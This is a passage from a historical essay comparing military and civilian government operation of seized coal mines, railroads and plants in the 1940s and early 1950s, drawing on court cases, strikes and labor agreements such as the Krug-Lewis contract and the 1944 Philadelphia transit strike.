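Lewis's main demand that spring was a health and welfare fund. He had asked the owners for one in 1945, to be financed by ten cents on every ton of coal, but had dropped the demand in return for better pay and vacation terms. Now he refused to discuss wages until they accepted a fund. The owners offered 18½ cents an hour more and said that welfare did not belong in wage talks. The miners struck on April 1. On May 10 Lewis announced a two-week truce, and at the White House that day the owners' chief negotiator accepted a fund "in principle," but his committee then overruled him.

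Truman signed the seizure order, *Executive Order 9728* (Truman, 1946), on May 21. It required Interior to return each mine within sixty days after the mine regained its earlier efficiency. But when the truce ended, most of the miners who had gone back to work left again, and by May 27 only 227 of the 4,109 seized mines were working.

Ickes had left office by then, and his successor, Julius Krug, negotiated a contract with Lewis. They signed it at the White House on May 29. The Krug-Lewis agreement raised pay by $1.85 a day, but its more unusual terms concerned welfare and safety:

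- The mines would pay five cents a ton into a fund for miners and families who lost income through sickness, disability, death or retirement. The government and the union would each choose one trustee, and those two would choose a third.
- Owners had long deducted money from wages for company-arranged medical care. The union would take over these deductions and arrange the care itself.
- The Bureau of Mines would write a safety code, and the government could discipline or replace a manager who violated it.
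- A union committee at each mine could order workers out of an area that it believed to be in immediate danger.

Until then, the Bureau of Mines could inspect mines but could not make owners follow its recommendations. Krug used the labor contract to make the bureau's rules binding, which Congress had not done. He also promised to make every mine provide workers' compensation, even in states where the law made it optional for employers, and he could shut a mine that refused.

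Krug still needed other agencies' approval. The Wage Stabilization Board approved the raise, and the Office of Price Administration let the owners charge about 40 cents more a ton. The next day, the owners protested that the agreement was unfair and ruinous.

No other operating agency made labor policy on this scale. The Army tried to stay out of bargaining, and when the Navy took over the oil refineries in October 1945, it put the workers back on their old terms. But the refinery workers returned as soon as the Navy arrived, which the miners did not do when Interior took over the mines. A military secretary facing several thousand idle mines might also have had to offer a new contract. The agreement shows that a civilian department could set new terms for a whole industry, but Krug probably did so more because so few miners were working than because he was a civilian.

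### Naval officers in a civilian department

Krug put Vice Admiral Ben Moreell in charge of the mines. Moreell was already at the White House for the signing, and a photograph at the Truman Library (1946) shows him in the background. When he reached the Navy's retirement age at the end of September, his deputy, Captain N. H. Collisson, took over as Coal Mines Administrator.

Naval officers were probably chosen for their experience and because the Navy could supply staff. Truman had already seen Moreell run the large construction battalions and handle the industrial dispute at the refineries. The Navy could also lend specialists. Its paymaster collected the welfare money, and Rear Admiral Joel Boone led the coalfield survey of medical care, housing and sanitation that the agreement had promised. Interior had expertise in coal but would have had to find these people elsewhere. This explanation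 is an inference, since Truman's order named only the Secretary of the Interior.

Under Moreell, the owners' managers still ran the mines. Mary van Kleeck, who wrote the introduction to Wieck's study, compared the federal administrator to a chief personnel manager for the industry, with the owners' authority always in the background. The union's convention that October called government operation a "fake and delusion."

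In June 1946 the administrators and the union agreed to shorten that summer's vacation, without cutting vacation pay, so that the mines could produce more coal. Brinley writes that output rose to twelve million tons a week, close to a summer record. The same managers and miners were producing the coal as before, but the miners now had a contract, so the increase does not show that naval officers managed mines well.

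Progress on the miners' welfare was slower. Boone's survey reported serious deficiencies in their living conditions, some of them long known. The welfare fund had collected $13.5 million by February 1947, but it still had no trustees to pay out benefits.

Moreell and Collisson's decisions sometimes favored the mine owners and sometimes the union. They based payments to the welfare fund on the weight of the coal shipped by rail, although the union wanted to use its weight before cleaning, which was greater. At first, they told managers not to give partial vacation pay to miners who had left a company during the year. After an arbitrator in Illinois ruled for the miners, Collisson applied the ruling to every soft-coal mine, and the owners accused him of appeasement.

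The officers were also eager to leave. TIME reported that Moreell was doing all he could to speed the return of the mines and had set up a test case on whether foremen could join the union, the issue that most divided the owners and the union. He brought the two sides together in September. Northern owners would accept the safety code, the welfare fund and unions for supervisors as a basis for talks, but Southern owners would not. Lewis could wait because he already had a good contract.

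After the deputy administrator released a group of mines in June, people questioned whether the government still held the Carter Coal Company's mines in West Virginia, and Truman issued a second order covering them.

The operation was part civilian and part military. Krug, the civilian secretary of the interior, had legal authority over the mines, signed the contract and answered to the president for it. A civilian bureau supplied the safety rules, while the administrators, accountants and leading doctor came from the Navy. There is no sign that using Navy staff made the administration harder on the miners, and Lewis usually directed his complaints at Krug. A government could therefore use military staff to run seized firms without giving the military department control.

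### The strike against the government

The agreement covered "the period of Government possession," but it also kept the parts of the 1945 contract that it did not change. One of these let either side ask for new negotiations at any time after March 1, 1946, and later end the contract. Lewis invoked it in October, accusing Krug of misinterpreting the terms on vacation pay and the welfare fund and demanding talks on wages and hours. Krug replied that the contract lasted as long as the seizure and could not be reopened.

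The congressional elections were a few weeks away. Attorney General Tom Clark advised on October 29 that Lewis could ask to reopen the contract, and talks began. After the elections Krug refused to bargain over Lewis's demands, and on November 14 he told Lewis to take them to the owners because the government was "only the interim custodian of these properties." Under Krug's plan, which Truman endorsed the next day, the government would keep the mines for up to two more months and return them on January 16 if the owners and the union had not agreed by then.

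Lewis rejected the plan and gave notice that the contract would end on November 20. Clark then advised that the union had no power to end it. This did not strictly contradict his earlier opinion, which concerned the right to ask for talks rather than the right to cancel, but the timing made it look as if the government had waited until after the election to say so.

Some officials doubted that they could convict Lewis under the War Labor Disputes Act. A memo in the FRASER archive, from the papers of Federal Reserve chairman Marriner Eccles, argued for "an all-out program" that included drafting men to mine coal and using troops to protect volunteers. Truman's advisers chose to go to court instead. On November 18 Judge Alan Goldsborough ordered Lewis to stop telling miners that the contract was ending. The War Department announced that the Coal Mines Administrator had not asked for its help,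 but that it would help if he did.

The miners walked out anyway. Railroads cut passenger service, cities dimmed their lights, and the administration approved requests from mine owners to fine individual strikers. Goldsborough found Lewis and the union in contempt of court, and on December 4 he fined the union $3.5 million and Lewis $10,000. Lewis called off the strike three days later.

The government may have delayed a settlement. Wieck cites a New York Post columnist's report that Lewis and the owners were close to an agreement on December 3, but dropped plans to announce it after a White House spokesman told them that Truman first wanted Lewis "slapped down" in court. Only one columnist is cited for this, though other reports also described private talks in those weeks. If the account is right, the government had become a party to the dispute with its own reasons to prolong it. That risk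 was greater at the mines than at a plant where the Army only carried out a Board order, because Krug had signed the contract that Lewis was trying to escape.

### United States v. United Mine Workers

The union's main defense was the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932, which generally barred federal courts from issuing injunctions in labor disputes. Chief Justice Vinson noted in his opinion for the Supreme Court that the United States had possessed and operated most of the country's soft-coal mines when the dispute arose. On March 6, 1947, the Court upheld the contempt convictions 7–2. It cut the union's fine to $700,000 on condition that Lewis withdraw his notice, which he did later that month.

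The justices were more divided on the reasons. They held five to four that the Norris-LaGuardia Act did not bind the government when it was the employer, and six to two that the miners had become federal employees when the government took the mines. Two justices in the majority on contempt thought that the Act protected the miners but that Lewis and the union had to obey the order until a court decided whether it was valid.

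Justice Frank Murphy dissented because he thought the dispute was still between miners and coal companies, despite "the temporary gloss of government possession." Krug's conduct gave this view some support, since he had sent Lewis to bargain with the owners four days before the government went to court as the miners' employer. The miners also had no civil service protections.

The ruling let a federal operator seek injunctions against workers that private mine owners could not obtain. It rested on the government's position as employer, so its reasoning would apply equally to the Army or to a civilian department. It also made a change of control less of a formality for workers, who could lose their protection against injunctions even if the same managers stayed in charge.

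### What knowing about coal achieved

On March 25, 1947, nineteen days after the ruling, a dust explosion killed 111 of the 142 men working in a mine at Centralia, Illinois. The mine was under government control, and state and federal inspectors had reported dangerous conditions there. Lewis accused Krug of murdering the men through "criminal negligence."

The Bureau of Mines had known about hazards across the industry. Lewis, citing its director, said that 1,723 inspections since the code took effect in July 1946 had found 46,521 violations, or 27 per inspection. Inspectors had found only two soft-coal mines that fully complied. Lewis was making a case against Krug, and many of the violations may have been minor. Without a similar count from before the seizure, it is unclear from these figures whether the mines had become safer or more dangerous.

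Expert inspection had not produced compliance. On April 3 Krug closed 518 mines, which employed 102,000 people, and required safety reviews before the other 2,013 could reopen. He had been able to discipline or replace managers over violations since the previous summer, but he closed mines on this scale only after Centralia. A spokesman for Illinois owners blamed the six-day week, saying it left too little time for maintenance. The owners had an interest in that explanation, but the government did want as much coal as possible, and closing mines for repairs reduced the supply.

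Interior's specialist knowledge was most useful for writing rules and finding hazards. It helped much less in getting managers to follow the rules, and there is little evidence that it helped with bargaining. Brinley concludes that neither the government nor the owners understood the economic and social consequences of the union's safety and welfare demands.

The mines stayed under government control for thirteen months, far longer than Truman's sixty-day rule seemed to allow. According to TIME, Collisson told a senator early in 1947 that the owners would not negotiate until the Supreme Court had ruled and Congress had acted on new labor laws. The government's authority to hold the mines was due to end on June 30. In that year's contract with the owners, the union again won major concessions on safety and welfare. Much of what Krug had granted the miners became part of their private contract,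 whereas at Hughes Tool maintenance of membership had ended when the government left.

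## Did the railroads fare differently under the Army and the Office of Defense Transportation?

The Interior Department took over the coal mines every time, so the coal record cannot show how the Army would have handled the same miners. The railroads come closer to a controlled comparison. The Army took over the national network in December 1943, the Office of Defense Transportation took it over in May 1946, and the Army did so again in 1948 and 1950. Much the same companies and unions were involved each time, and the presidents' orders repeated whole paragraphs almost word for word. But conditions other than the operator also changed over these years, as the Second World War ended and the courts gave the government a new legal power to use against strikers.

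| Seizure | Operator | Main legal basis | Strikes during possession | Time to end the dispute or the strike threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1943 | War Department | 1916 Army appropriations act | None | Three weeks |
| May 1946 | Office of Defense Transportation | 1916 act, section 9 as amended in 1943, First War Powers Act | National strike of two days | Eight days |
| May 1948 | Department of the Army | 1916 act | None, under a court order | Two months |
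| July and August 1950 | Department of the Army | 1916 act | Two waves of "sick" strikes, one partial strike | Nearly two years |

Judging by the table alone, the Army kept the trains running better and the Office reached a settlement much faster, but the details weaken both impressions.

### The Army's three weeks

Railroad unions had called strikes for December 30, 1943. Three days earlier, in *Executive Order 9412*, Roosevelt (1943) ordered the Secretary of War to take over the railroads. He allowed the Secretary to set pay within wartime wage limits, but told him to leave the companies' managers in charge as far as possible. The Army had prepared a long plan for operating the railroads, dated the same day as the order and listed in *National archives* (2016), a guide to Army transport records.

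TIME's *LABOR* (1944) describes the start of the takeover at the Union Pacific's headquarters in Omaha. A major and a lieutenant colonel arrived at eight in the morning with a mimeographed copy of the order. The company's president, Bill Jeffers, offered them whatever they needed, and his assistant handed them an advertising folder with a map of the railroad. The Army gave seven railroad heads the rank of colonel. Frederick Williamson of the New York Central took charge of the eastern region, and the other six continued in their usual jobs. The Army also sent a lieutenant to a four-mile railroad in Pennsylvania with two employees, but decided four days later that the railroad did not need him.

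Trains ran as usual, and the companies kept the fares. The Army knew more about railroads than the scene in Omaha suggests. Its chief of transportation, Major General C. P. Gross, had a staff of borrowed railroad men who were already working with the companies to move troops and supplies. Both agencies that held the railroads in the 1940s therefore had some expertise in transport.

The seizure prevented the strike but did not make the unions any happier. Three unions said they had only postponed their walkout. Fifteen others, with 1.1 million members, had already given in but were angry about how Roosevelt had treated them. They had waited more than a year for a raise, and he intervened the day before they were due to argue their case before the National Mediation Board, the permanent agency for railroad disputes. Their anger had little to do with the Army, which returned the railroads on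 January 18, 1944, when the threat of strikes had passed.

### The Office and the strike of May 1946

By the spring of 1946 the wartime no-strike pledge was over. Twenty unions were negotiating with the railroads, and eighteen of them accepted an arbitrated raise of 16 cents an hour. The engineers' union, led by Alvanley Johnston, and the trainmen's union, led by A. F. Whitney, refused and called a strike for May 18.

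Truman seized the railroads the day before. His order, in the Truman Library's *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads* (1946), shows how a civilian office could use a power that Congress had given to the Secretary of War. The order quoted the sentence in the 1916 act that named the Secretary, then transferred his functions under it to the Office's director. Roosevelt probably relied on a similar transfer in his 1944 trucking order. The rest of the 1946 order was close to Roosevelt's railroad order, with the companies' managers staying and dividends allowed to continue. But it kept the existing terms of employment and did not expressly let the director set pay.

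In a statement reproduced by the Truman Library (1946), Truman named the Office's director, J. Monroe Johnson, as operator and asked every railroad employee to stay on duty. The two unions postponed their strike for five days. Truman then offered a raise of 18½ cents an hour, with the extra 2½ cents replacing the work-rule changes the unions wanted. The companies and the other eighteen unions accepted, but Whitney and Johnston did not, and the strike began on May 23.

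The strike stopped almost all rail traffic while the Office of Defense Transportation was the railroads' legal operator. The National WWII Museum's *Wages and Working Conditions* reports that only 100 passenger trains ran, along with fewer than 300 of the country's 24,000 freight trains. The Southern Pacific alone had nearly 18,000 loaded freight cars standing on its lines.

Truman responded with a radio address on the night of May 24. According to the Truman Library transcript (1946), he told the strikers that the government was running the railroads and that they were striking against it. If too few returned by four o'clock the next afternoon, he said, he would call on the Army "to assist the Office of Defense Transportation" and to protect anyone who came to work. He planned to use soldiers but leave the civilian office in charge.

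At four o'clock on May 25, Truman asked Congress for temporary power to draft strikers into the armed forces. According to History Matters, a history teaching site, he also wanted power to strip them of their seniority. During the speech, the secretary of the Senate handed him a note saying that the unions had settled on his terms. The House passed the draft bill anyway, but the Senate defeated it.

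It is doubtful that the threat of the draft broke the strike, because the unions were already settling when Truman made the request in public. Word of it could have reached the hotel where his aide John Steelman was negotiating with Whitney and Johnston. But they had known since the previous night that the Army might help run the trains, and the public was turning against them. *Disaster Averted* (1946), a report in New Zealand's *Ashburton Guardian*, gives Whitney's own explanation, that the strike could not go on indefinitely because people needed food and other essentials. The shortages were real, but Whitney had just lost and had some reason to present his retreat as concern for the public.

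The strikers got the 18½ cents that Truman had offered before they walked out, and gave up the rule changes they wanted for a year. Johnson's office had little to do with the settlement. Steelman negotiated, Truman set the terms, and the War Department provided the threat. The quick settlement in 1946 is therefore poor evidence that a civilian specialist was good at resolving disputes.

### What could the Office do for itself?

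The Office had no large force of its own to put on the trains, but it could borrow from the Army. Truman's order allowed Johnson to ask the Secretary of War for guards, equipment and manpower, and directed the Secretary to provide what he thought necessary. *Executive Order 9736* (Truman, 1946) included the same arrangement when it gave the Office the small Monongahela Connecting Railroad three weeks after the strike.

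Both the Army and the Office of Defense Transportation depended on the railroads' own workers, since even the Army could not have replaced the crews of a national network. During the war, the Southern Railway had trained about 6,000 officers and men to run military railroads overseas. Men like these could have kept some essential trains moving, but the strike had stopped well over 20,000 freight trains.

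The seized railroads had much less need for a large government staff as long as the companies' own workers stayed. In the seizure that began in 1950, the Army assigned only 55 people full-time to the country's railroads. A small office could probably have done that job too, since the companies did nearly all the work. A small staff was a greater disadvantage when an owner refused to cooperate and the government had to find its own managers.

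The best evidence on that problem comes from the Toledo, Peoria and Western, an Illinois railroad whose owners refused to settle with their unions. The Office took it over in 1942 and ran it for about three and a half years. Willcox and Landis compare the official in charge to a receiver, an outsider whom a court appoints to run a troubled company. This shows that a civilian office could run one small railroad for years without its owners' help, but the seizure did not change the owners' minds. After they regained control, they began what Willcox and Landis call a virtual lockout, and local businesses sued to restore service. A district court tried to put the railroad under a receiver. In 1946 an appeals court overruled that plan but ordered the railroad to maintain service and barred strikers from interfering with it.

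The result was similar to the Army's at S. A. Woods. Both the military and the civilian operator could keep a business running against its owner's wishes, but neither could make the owner accept a settlement that would last after the government left.

The Office controlled its other seized businesses less directly and mostly needed the existing managers to keep running them. Its protest procedure for the Midwestern trucking companies it took in 1944 suited an office that had to rely on many separate owners. In November 1945, after a strike, Truman gave it Capital Transit, which ran Washington's streetcars and buses. The Office also held Great Lakes boats and facilities in New York Harbor.

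### The injunction of 1948

When the unions and the railroads deadlocked again in May 1948, Truman used the 1916 act to put the Secretary of the Army in charge of the railroads. His order, *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads* (Truman Library, 1948), again left the managers in place. It kept the existing terms of employment until the president or the Secretary changed them, and allowed a final settlement to include back pay.

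The Supreme Court's 1947 ruling in the coal case gave the government a stronger legal position than Johnson had had two years earlier. Government lawyers asked Judge Goldsborough, who had fined Lewis, for an injunction. He found that the United States had become the railroad workers' employer when it seized the railroads, and he ordered the unions not to strike. The railroad companies still directed operations, but in his view only because the Secretary of the Army had delegated that power to them and could take it back.

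The unions objected that they had lost the right to strike while the companies had lost almost nothing. The Railway Labor Executives Association demanded that the government take the railroads' revenues, as it had taken control of their employees, and bargain over wages itself. The government refused and insisted that the unions and companies reach their own agreement, which they eventually did.

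Willcox and Landis suggest several reasons for this refusal, including the coming election and a dislike of compulsory arbitration. Goldsborough accepted a more favorable explanation, that private negotiation would make a lasting peace more likely. This explanation had some merit, since terms imposed during a seizure often lapsed when the government left. But staying out of the talks was not neutral in its effects once the government had also prevented the workers from striking.

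### The Army's long stay, 1950–1952

The longest national seizure began with one railroad. In June 1950 the Switchmen's Union struck the Rock Island and several other western lines. TIME's *LABOR* column reported that the union's leader, Art Glover, ended the strike on the other lines but continued it on the Rock Island to test whether a legal railroad strike was still possible. Truman put the Army in charge of the line on July 8, the government obtained an injunction, and Glover gave in within hours.

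The conductors' and trainmen's unions then called a national strike for August 28. On August 27, Truman ordered the Army to take over the other major railroads. Kirkpatrick (2007), in *When an Army at war must help at home*, recounts that the Assistant Secretary of the Army telegraphed both sides to ask if they would work under Army control. Both agreed, and the unions called off the strike. With the Korean War two months old and troops scarce, the Army assigned 46 officers, a sergeant and eight civilian clerks to the railroads.

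The Army did even less than it had in 1943. The fullest account is in *Brief for Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers, Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen* (O'Brien, Weyand and colleagues), which three railroad unions filed in the 1952 steel case. The brief attacked the seizure, but it drew much of its account from testimony and exhibits in the unions' own court case. Within days of the seizure, the Army signed agreements that returned operation to each company, and kept only the rights it needed to prevent a stoppage. It raised no flags, made no inventory of the property and stationed no officer at the individual railroads. The Commerce Department did more to make its control of the steel mills visible in 1952.

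The Army set up regional offices and again put railroad executives in uniform to run them. A 1950 photograph caption in Utah Digital Newspapers identifies John Farrington, the head of the Rock Island, as an Army colonel directing 21 railroads from Chicago. Farrington had the advantage of knowing the business, but he came from management's side of the dispute, so the unions had good reason to doubt his neutrality.

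Workers tested the Army's control several times. In mid-December 1950 trainmen in Chicago reported sick in large numbers, and within a day 50,000 were idle in ten cities, according to TIME. The Army sought court action, Truman appealed to the workers by radio, and the stoppage ended after about two days. Switchmen reported sick again early in 1951. According to TIME's *LABOR* column, appeals brought back only some of them this time, and the strike ended when the Army ordered the rest to work or be fired.

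That February the Army also ordered a raise of 12½ cents an hour for yard workers and 5 cents for train crews, so the threat of dismissal may not have been the only reason for peace. The raise was less than half of what the companies had already offered and the unions had rejected. When some companies refused to pay it, the Army suggested more bargaining and did not force them.

In March 1952 the engineers, firemen and conductors struck part of the New York Central and a terminal railroad in St. Louis. A court ordered them back to work two days later. The companies and the major unions settled on May 21, and the Army returned the railroads on May 23.

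### Did Army possession weaken bargaining?

O'Brien and colleagues argued that the companies had stopped bargaining seriously because they expected the president to protect them from a strike. They counted seven earlier railroad seizures between 1943 and 1950 that could have led the companies to expect this. During the latest seizure, they wrote, the railroads had earned $1.66 billion after taxes, while about 150,000 engineers, firemen and conductors worked for 1948 wages, in most cases with only a small raise from the Army.

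The unions' best evidence came from the March 1952 strike. A vice president of the New York Central, who chaired the eastern railroads' negotiating committee, telephoned the union leaders and offered to fly to Cleveland to meet them. He said he would consider much better terms than the companies had discussed before. When the court stopped the strike, he canceled the meeting. This is the unions' account of a private conversation, but it is what one would expect if the companies feared a strike more than an Army seizure.

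The seizure also affected two unions whose disputes had not caused it. The trainmen and conductors had called the August 1950 strike. The engineers and firemen had presented their demands by then but did not start bargaining until the Army had taken over the railroads, so they began negotiating without the right to strike. This would have done them little harm if the seizure had been short, but it lasted long enough to turn an emergency measure against one strike into a general ban on railroad strikes.

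The Army repeatedly told the unions that wages and working conditions were matters for them and the companies. Truman's orders left both sides free to agree on changes. The government's lawyers defended the seizure itself mainly under the 1916 act. Bargaining continued on some subjects. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that the unions and railroads had signed more than a hundred contracts since the seizure began, some requiring workers to join the union. The Army had ruled that these contracts did not need its approval.

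The railroads would presumably have made profits without a seizure too, so the $1.66 billion is weaker evidence than it looks. The unions were also partly responsible for their members' low wages, because they had turned down a larger raise than the Army ordered. The central complaint is still convincing. Willcox and Landis had made much the same criticism after the 1948 seizure, and they were not arguing a case of their own.

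### How much did the operator matter?

The 1943 and 1946 seizures are the most useful to compare, because both times the government left the companies in charge and the War Labor Disputes Act made it a crime to urge a strike. Roosevelt did not cite that act when he seized the railroads in 1943, but Willcox and Landis note a federal court ruling that its penalties also covered property seized under other laws, so the threat of prosecution was probably much the same. In 1943, however, a railroad strike would have interrupted supplies to armies in combat, and unions had promised not to strike during the war. By May 1946 the fighting was over and workers across the country were striking, so the two unions might well have walked out even if the Army had held the railroads.

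The law probably explains more of the difference between 1946 and 1948 than the change of operator does. If Johnson had held the railroads in 1948, the government could still have asked Goldsborough for the same order. Injunctions made an openly declared strike much riskier for a union, although the "sick" strikes showed that they did not guarantee obedience.

Union tactics changed as well. In 1946, Whitney and Johnston shut down railroads across the country, which put great pressure on everyone to settle. The unions were more careful in later disputes. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that the switchmen who struck the Rock Island still moved troops and war supplies, and accepted the government's word about which goods those were. The 1952 strike covered only part of the network. These tactics did less damage, but they gave the government and the companies less reason to end the dispute quickly.

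The Army had some advantages. The 1916 act gave powers to its secretary, so Truman did not have to transfer them, and it could commission executives as officers. The Army could also send help directly. When a blizzard trapped a train with 226 people aboard in the Sierra Nevada in January 1952, soldiers with tracked snow vehicles joined the rescue. These advantages made little difference to ordinary train service, which the same companies provided under both operators.

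The Army's small role probably helped the last seizure continue for nearly two years. With 55 people assigned full-time and the trains mostly running, staying placed little burden on the Army. The Office could not have waited that long in May 1946, because the strike had already shut down the railroads.

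## Did workers cooperate more with soldiers or with civilians?

Workers usually went back to work after a seizure, whether soldiers or civilians took over. Chalmers and Derber (1950), in *Problems and Policies of Dispute Settlement and Wage Stabilization*, count 40 seizures in cases that the War Labor Board sent to the president, and in practically all of them production resumed or continued. They and their contributors had held senior posts at the Board or related agencies, so they had some interest in calling its system a success. But their count fits Edwin Witte's finding that the hard-coal miners of 1945 were the only wartime strikers who did not go back. Witte added, in a passage that Willcox and Landis quote, that no law compelled strikers to return and that it was often doubtful until the last minute whether seizure would work.

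Neither count is broken down by operating agency, but the individual cases allow a rough comparison. Frankfurter's appendix lists about a dozen stoppages that continued or broke out during government possession. At least six of them happened under civilian agencies: four in coal, one on the railroads in 1946 and one in meatpacking. Civilian agencies held about 20 of the seized businesses and industries, so roughly a third of their seizures had such a stoppage. The Army and the Navy held a little over 40, and about one in seven of their seizures had one.

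The military's advantage comes mostly from the coal seizures. Without them, the known civilian stoppages fall to two in about fifteen, close to the military rate. The numbers are so small that one or two overlooked strikes would change the result.

### Why the counts mislead

The employer had defied the Board in 19 of Chalmers and Derber's 40 cases, and the union had in the other 21. When the employer had defied the Board, workers had good reason to welcome the government. They cheered the Navy's arrival at Kearny in 1941, and at S. A. Woods they never struck. Such cases are little evidence of whether workers preferred soldiers or civilians. The 21 union cases would be a better test, but Chalmers and Derber do not list who operated the firms or how long strikers took to return.

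The agencies also received different kinds of disputes. The Army got many of the hardest disputes at single firms, such as Montgomery Ward and a Philadelphia transit company whose white employees were striking to keep Black workers out of better jobs. But it never had to get several hundred thousand miners back to work, as Interior did.

Timing also favored the military. Most of its seizures came during the Second World War, when a strike looked like a betrayal of the troops. The no-strike pledge was already weakening during the war, as stoppages in the Board's disputes rose from 420 in 1942 to 1,629 in 1944. After Japan surrendered in August 1945, neither labor nor management acted on Truman's request to renew the pledge. The big civilian seizures of meatpacking, railroads and soft coal followed in 1946. The Navy's refinery seizure of October 1945 is an exception, since the strikers went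 back to work at once although the war was over.

Even during the war, a patriotic appeal worked only if workers believed their jobs mattered to the war. Chalmers and Derber write that compliance became a bigger problem late in the war, especially in industries with little connection to it. At Cleveland Graphite Bronze, which made bearings for vehicles and aircraft, the union accused the company of exaggerating its share of war work to exploit employees, according to the Encyclopedia of Cleveland History's *Cleveland Graphite Bronze Seizure*. A strike there led to more than two months of Army control in the fall of 1944.

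### The Philadelphia transit strike

The Philadelphia Transportation Company ran the city's streetcars, buses and subway. Time's *Trouble in Philadelphia* reported that the company's 600 Black employees had worked in menial jobs until it promoted eight of them to motorman. On August 1, 1944, the day of the new motormen's first trial run, white operators arrived at the carbarns before dawn and said they were sick. By noon the whole system had stopped.

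James McMenamin, who led the strike, told the crowd, "It's white against black!" Frank Carney, the head of an independent union at the company, helped him. The CIO's Transport Workers Union, which represented most of the workers, supported the promotions but could not get its members to work. Because the union opposed the strike, the War Labor Board took no action and the case went straight to Roosevelt, according to Temple University's *Timeline*. The government therefore had no union leadership that it could press to call off the strike.

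Many of the city's 900,000 war workers had to walk, hitchhike or stay home, and the armed services estimated that war production lost at least 500,000 hours because of the strike. On the first night, Black teenagers smashed windows in several neighborhoods, and police arrested 300 people, most of them Black. Two days later, two white men in a passing car shot a thirteen-year-old Black boy in the chest.

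On the evening of August 3 Roosevelt put Major General Philip Hayes in charge. Hayes first tried methods that had worked at other plants, appealing to the strikers by radio and having two soldiers raise a flag over their headquarters. About 2,000 strikers sang the national anthem, and McMenamin urged them to go to work at 5:30 the next morning. Then a striker asked what would happen if the Army took back the Black motormen. The crowd jeered McMenamin, and by morning he had changed his mind. According to the postal workers' union APWU (2003), Hayes also warned that delay was "measured in the blood of American soldiers overseas," but the strikers still refused to go to work.

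Troops moved in on August 5. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Transportation Company (PTC) Strike* puts their number at 4,000, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FDR sent federal troops to break a racially tense transit strike* (2026) at about 5,000, and Time at 8,000. The troops had orders to guard the vehicles and replace operators who refused to work. The Army posted notices giving the strikers until Monday, August 7, to return. Anyone who stayed out would lose his job and his draft deferment, and could not take other work for the rest of the war. Federal authorities arrested McMenamin, Carney and two others under the War Labor Disputes Act, and a grand jury began questioning 35 strikers.

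The strike ended the next day, when most of the workers signed cards pledging to return. Soldiers rode the streetcars until August 17 to keep the peace. Hayes made no concession on the promotions. He had little legal room to make one, since the War Labor Disputes Act did not require an operating agency to keep terms of employment that violated the president's order against discrimination. Black drivers were at work by early September, and the company had sixteen of them by October.

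The strike is especially useful as evidence because the operator stayed the same while the result changed. On August 4, a general, a flag and an appeal to patriotism failed to end the strike. By August 6 the strikers had given in, after Hayes added thousands of soldiers and serious personal penalties. Because he added both at once, it is hard to say which mattered more. The soldiers could drive the streetcars and protect anyone who wanted to work, while the penalties gave strikers a strong reason to return.

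### The draft as a punishment

Many men in essential industries were civilians only because their jobs gave them draft deferments. If they refused to do those jobs, the government had an obvious argument for drafting them. It first acted on this argument in June 1941, when draft boards in Los Angeles began reclassifying strikers at North American Aviation. General Lewis Hershey, the head of the draft system, then told boards everywhere to cancel the deferments of workers whose strikes impeded defense. Secretary of War Stimson fully approved.

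After that the government threatened strikers with the draft more often than it drafted them. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* describes elaborate plans in the fall of 1943 to induct striking miners and order them back to work. In the spring of 1944 striking foremen in Detroit faced a similar threat, but their strike ended before any had to report. In Philadelphia the Army referred four strike leaders to the draft authorities, who reclassified two and ordered them to an induction center. *Work or fight*, a study of the draft's use against workers, also concludes that this use was mostly limited, though losing deferments, or the threat of losing them, influenced several important disputes.

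The War Department accepted using the draft as a weapon in particular strikes but opposed using it that way in general. It objected even more to drafting people simply for leaving essential jobs or working in nonessential ones. In January 1943 the civilian War Manpower Commission told draft boards to give more weight to a man's job than to his dependents. Local boards refused to follow the policy because it meant drafting fathers, and Congress ended it that December. Representative James Wadsworth, who had helped write the draft law, said it "never was intended to be used as a club." Grenville Clark, another early champion of the draft, feared that the Army would become a kind of penal institution.

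The "work or fight" program of December 1944, which drafted men who left essential jobs without permission, confirmed many of the Army's doubts. The Army had planned to give these men short training and release them to war industry if they were willing. Ralph Gow, who had taken over S. A. Woods and now headed the Industrial Personnel Division, thought it unrealistic to expect that men drafted for failing to work would go willingly. None of the drafted men returned to industry. One officer called the program "undemocratic, discriminatory." Another objected that a man drafted as a punishment would have the same privileges as soldiers who had risked their lives.

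The program may still have frightened some people into staying at work. Anna Rosenberg, the War Manpower Commission's regional director in New York, believed it was stopping many workers from leaving. But its effect is hard to separate from other pressures that winter. In January and February 1945, about 400,000 people entered the most urgent war jobs, while at least 300,000 left such jobs to look for peacetime work. The Army had its own reason to criticize the program, because it wanted a national service law that would let the government assign civilians to jobs.

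The draft threat probably worked better in Philadelphia because it was specific. A striker could satisfy Hayes's demands by returning to one job by a set date. The broader program tried to influence the decisions of workers across the country, many of whom were already thinking about life after the war.

### Other penalties

Seizing agencies could use other penalties, but they often needed civilian offices to apply them. In the overtime dispute at the San Francisco machine shops, the War Labor Board canceled some of the union's privileges at the Navy's request, and the Office of Economic Stabilization denied extra gasoline coupons to workers who refused overtime. The Navy also threatened to use the War Manpower Commission to keep dismissed workers from getting other jobs. A civilian operator could have asked the same offices for help. Even with these penalties, the Navy could not leave the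 shops quickly.

Chalmers and Derber found that economic penalties such as withdrawing contracts or deferments did little in the few Board cases where the government tried them. The government often doubted that the penalties were legal or feared that they would hurt production. It used the criminal penalties of the War Labor Disputes Act only once, against a few local union leaders, presumably in the Philadelphia prosecution.

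### What each side wanted from the operator

Managers wanted the Army to punish strike leaders, and they also hoped to introduce new plant rules and end union limits on output. Unions wanted the Army to remove unfriendly supervisors, and they also sought more rights for shop stewards, figures on wages and production, and a direct hearing for old grievances. At Montgomery Ward, a CIO union demanded changes to all the basic terms of employment at some of the seized properties, but the seizure ended before anyone had to decide on these demands.

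The Army's checks on punishment probably made it safer for strikers to return, and its reluctance to change the terms of employment gave them less to gain by staying out. The Interior Department negotiated directly with the coal miners, who learned that they could get a better offer by striking against the government.

Interior's approach may have made strikes more likely, but the department had few alternatives because the country needed coal quickly. The Army could refuse to bargain at a tannery partly because the government could do without the leather.

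### Uniforms, penalties or better terms?

Six strikes that were under way at the takeover, or resumed within days of it, give some idea of how quickly workers returned and what persuaded them.

| Strike | Operator | Time until workers returned | Terms or threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salem tanneries, 1943 | Army | 82 percent within two days | No promise to meet the union's demand |
| Fall River mills, 1944 | Army | One week | Seniority still unsettled |
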